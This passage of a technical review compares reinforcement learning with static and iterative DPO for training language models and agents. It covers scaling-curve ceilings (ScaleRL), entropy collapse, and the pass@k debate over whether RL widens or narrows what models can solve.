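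The effects of the training stages are even harder to separate in *Limite 1B*. Its developers used three reinforcement-learning runs. In one they doubled the learning rate because the reward was rising too slowly. Between the second and third they went back to supervised fine-tuning, which also doubled the length of text the model could handle, from about 65,000 to 131,000 tokens. The first run made 19 updates on average before refreshing the model that generated the answers, so it was semi-online on the scale used here. With so many changes along the way, a higher final score can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

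Research agents, which search the web over many steps to answer a question, provide a simpler comparison. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 recorded searches by stronger models, then trained it with static DPO on 21,000 pairs. They argue that a strong agent does not need online reinforcement learning. Their results table also includes two other agents before and after reinforcement learning. Each cell below gives the score after supervised fine-tuning, then the score after the next stage.

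| Agent | Next stage | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | static DPO | 47.6, 51.5 | 24.2, 26.6 | 10.6, 12.8 | 11.7, 13.8 |
| DeepDive-9B | reinforcement learning | not given | 15.7, 15.1 | 5.6, 6.3 | not given |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | reinforcement learning | 66.0, 74.1 | 28.3, 44.1 | 24.4, 35.3 | 23.9, 30.6 |

Reinforcement learning added between 7 and 16 points to WebSailor-v2 but almost nothing to DeepDive. DPO gave OffSeeker small but consistent gains, such as four more correct answers out of 103 on GAIA. Most of OffSeeker's strength came from imitating stronger models, since its fine-tuned version already matched WebExplorer-8B, a reinforcement-learning agent of the same size, on GAIA. After DPO, OffSeeker beat WebExplorer on three of six benchmarks and lost on the other three, including by 5.2 points on BrowseComp-ZH.

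To build OffSeeker's preference pairs, the researchers used a language model's scores rather than a checkable reward, pairing the best two attempts at each question with the worst two. The agents also differ in size and data. The comparison shows that static training can produce a competitive small agent, but WebSailor-v2's results suggest that reinforcement learning can add much more in some cases. Running reinforcement learning from OffSeeker's DPO checkpoint would show whether the agent could still improve after DPO.

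Cost is the stronger argument for OffSeeker. In a trial of GRPO, 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Zhou and colleagues report no search fees for their static method. That figure seems to leave out the searches that produced the training data, though developers can reuse recorded searches without paying again.

### A ceiling that moves

To find out whether reinforcement learning itself levels off, researchers have to run it for much longer than most of these experiments did. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor-hours on the question. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems. Every 100 steps, they measured the average success rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection, and fitted a curve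 to the results:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the success rate after an amount of computing $C$, and $R_0$ is the rate at the start. $A$ is the asymptote, the rate that the curve approaches but never reaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the amount of computing that achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Their recipe, called ScaleRL, had a $B$ of about 2 in one experiment. With that value, the curve rises as follows:

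| Computing, as a multiple of $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ | Share of the possible gain, % | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | |
| 1 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 30 |
| 4 | 94 | 14 |
| 8 | 98 | 4 |

In ScaleRL's longest run, which lasted 7,400 steps, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. Performance kept improving far beyond the length of a typical iterative DPO experiment, but with predictably diminishing returns. ScaleRL has no KL penalty, so its performance ceiling can't come from a fixed reference model.

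Several changes moved the ceiling:

| Change | Effect on the ceiling $A$ |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| CISPO or GSPO loss instead of DAPO's | Rose by a large margin |
| Leaving out groups of answers with identical rewards | Rose |
| Retiring problems solved at least 90 per cent of the time | Rose |
| Allowing 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | Rose, after a slower start |
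| Larger batches | Rose, after a slower start |
| A larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | Rose substantially |
| 8, 16, 24 or 32 answers per problem, with the same total | Hardly changed |

The effect of numerical precision is the most revealing, because rounding errors caused much of the 0.52 ceiling in the less precise run. The program that writes the answers and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio used in the loss. Anyone who had seen only the less precise run could have mistaken its ceiling for a limit of reinforcement learning.

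The effects also overlap. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, most versions still approached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they rose. The estimate of $A$ varied by about 0.02 across three identical runs, so smaller differences between recipes mean little. The paper's summary therefore lists the choice of problems among the things that mainly affect speed, even though retiring easy problems had raised the ceiling in the earlier tests.

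In these experiments, using more compute meant training on the same problems more times. The ceilings therefore apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and performance may have levelled off partly because the model had nothing left to learn from some of them. Removing easy problems from training helped, which suggests this explanation. A run that kept adding new problems would show how much of the ceiling is due to the data.

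Whether training appears to plateau also depends on the test. With smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated while the score on held-out problems was still rising.

### Does the curve have to flatten?

A sigmoid has a ceiling by construction, so fitting one can't prove that the ceiling exists. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared it with a curve that has no ceiling:

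$$R_C = R_0 + B_{\mathrm{lin}} \log(C/C_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the success rate, and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute. Success rates can't exceed 100 per cent, so this curve must eventually stop fitting, but it could hold over the whole range of compute that anyone uses for training.

Researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 maths problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Over the first 200 steps, a sigmoid, which levels off, and a curve without a ceiling both fitted the two runs almost perfectly. The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The maths-only run stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling. The run that included programming levelled off on several tests and in its average score, and the sigmoid predicted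 it better.

Two runs are too few to show why they differed, and a doubling covers only a short part of either curve. Still, the result weakens the case that all runs plateau at current training lengths. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of training, both formulas approximate the same process over a limited range. A good fit to part of a run is therefore weak evidence of where the run will end.

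### Why varied answers run out

One proposed cause of the ceiling is the loss of entropy, which Lanchantin and colleagues saw in online DPO and GRPO alike. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide published with the verl training software, describes the work of Cui and colleagues, who related entropy $H$ to performance $R$ within a run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and data. Performance rises as entropy falls, and it stops at $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero. In effect, the model becomes more accurate by making its outputs less varied, and at zero entropy they cannot become any less varied. A summary of the same work, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reports that after 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gain.

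*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning makes successful tokens more probable, so the model explores less, finds fewer new kinds of success and reinforces a narrower set of answers, which reduces exploration further. Reinforcing a token that was already likely lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. In practice, likely tokens tend to have higher advantages, so entropy falls. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of this fall.

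Any model that learns the right answers becomes more certain, so a correlation within a run does not show that falling entropy limits performance. Cui and colleagues therefore tried to keep entropy up. Their methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, limit the updates on tokens that have both a high probability and a high advantage. Compared with ordinary GRPO, KL-Cov raised the average score over seven maths tests by 2.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 6.4 for one with 32 billion. About two-thirds of the larger gain came from two AIME tests of 30 problems each, but scores on the other five still rose by 3.1 points on average.

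The gains support the idea that ordinary GRPO stops improving partly because it narrows too quickly. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher and it also scored better, whereas the formula with unchanged constants predicts lower scores at higher entropy. The ceiling $b - a$ therefore applies only to a particular training recipe.

Raising the temperature alone seems to be a weaker remedy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that it delays the loss of entropy but doesn't prevent it. The same may be true of DPO-VP's final rounds, which used a higher temperature but ended too soon to tell.

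### New abilities or better odds?

A model can become more accurate by learning to solve new problems or by solving familiar ones more consistently. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, separated these possibilities with a measure called pass@k. A problem counts as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

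$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, the score mainly shows how many problems the model can ever solve.

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose training doubles the success rate on the easier half of a benchmark but nearly eliminates success on the harder half:

| | Success rate, easier half | Success rate, harder half | Pass@1, % | Pass@256, % |
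|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.02 | 21 | 99.7 |
| After training | 0.80 | 0.001 | 40 | 61 |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning than their starting models when given one or a few attempts, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than the trained version when both had 128 attempts. In the researchers' own training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but reduces the range of problems they can solve.

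They also tested several possible remedies:

- Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's helped slightly but did not close the gap, so lower entropy is only part of the explanation.
- Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped slightly.
- A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so staying closer to the starting model did not preserve its range.
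- Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results.

The last result seems to conflict with the finding that the choice of loss can change the performance ceiling. But Yue and colleagues trained on only 2,000 problems, and Khatri and colleagues found that methods often differ in performance, or even change rank, only when trained with much more compute.

Imitating a stronger model did extend the range. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its starting model at every $k$. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning can only learn from answers the policy can already sample, whereas another model's solutions add outside information.

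Lucky guesses don't explain the pass@k result in mathematics, at least on the few problems checked. A model with hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing can hardly explain similar results in programming either, because an answer there has to pass a set of tests. The claim that every line of reasoning was already present in the starting model has weaker support, because one of the main analyses behind it used only two problems.

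DPO shows a similar pattern. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B one round of DPO, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.2 to 75.8 per cent, but the share of problems it solved within eight attempts rose only from 87.8 to 88.8 per cent. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, it shares this limit with DPO.

### When training does widen the range

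*ProRL* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 updates on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the run took 16,000 processor-hours, and the model learned solution strategies beyond those it started with. The run used a KL penalty, periodic resets and entropy controls to keep training stable. Huang and colleagues' theory recommends a similar combination, in which a penalty for moving away from a recent policy keeps good but rare answers from disappearing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the starting model if the problems come in a suitable order.

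Cheng and colleagues found that the same training could raise or lower pass@1024. Their most common result, like that of Yue and colleagues, was that pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the starting model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34.0 to 51.0. On CodeContests, a programming benchmark, pass@1024 moved in one direction after training on mathematics alone and in the opposite direction after training that also included programming problems. Training can therefore expand or shrink the range of problems a model can solve, depending on the training problems, the test and the starting model.

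They compared the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66, down from 3.24. But 12.7 per cent of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. For example, on one programming question, all of the starting model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster.

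Such strategies aren't necessarily new. If the starting model used a particular strategy in 5 per cent of its answers, that strategy would be absent from a set of 16 samples 44 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues explain both outcomes without assuming that training creates new strategies. In their theory, a model chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training keeps only the strategies that earn the most reward on the training problems, and leaves their proportions relative to one another unchanged.

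Suppose a model uses strategies X, Y and Z for 50, 40 and 10 per cent of its answers, and training rewards X and Y equally but not Z. Afterwards the proportions are 56, 44 and 0, and the model can no longer solve a new problem that requires Z. If training had rewarded only Z, the model's success rate on that problem would have risen from 10 per cent to nearly 100. Problems with a success rate near $1/k$ matter most for pass@k, because a small change in that rate determines whether $k$ attempts are enough.

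The theory describes a simplified limit in which the KL penalty vanishes and training problems don't interfere with one another. Even so, it explains how both sides' measurements can be correct. It also implies that the dispute is partly about definitions. If a model used a strategy once in 100,000 attempts before training and in most attempts afterwards, the training made a large practical difference even though the model could already use the strategy.

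### Open models and frontier models

Most of these ceilings come from openly available models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, trained on fixed sets of problems. Developers of the largest models can lift the limits that held those runs back by using larger models, longer answers and more problems. Khatri and colleagues note that the computing used for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta has reported that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

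Rising scores from such models show that their developers have not reached a general limit, but they don't show which part of the training caused the gains. A new model may combine better pretraining, more imitation of strong solutions, new problems, longer answers and a different loss. To show that reinforcement learning caused the gains, a developer would have to publish ablations, which are runs that leave out or replace one component at a time. The most useful ablation would replace reinforcement learning with more iterative DPO and keep the starting checkpoint, amount of computing, problems and checker the same.
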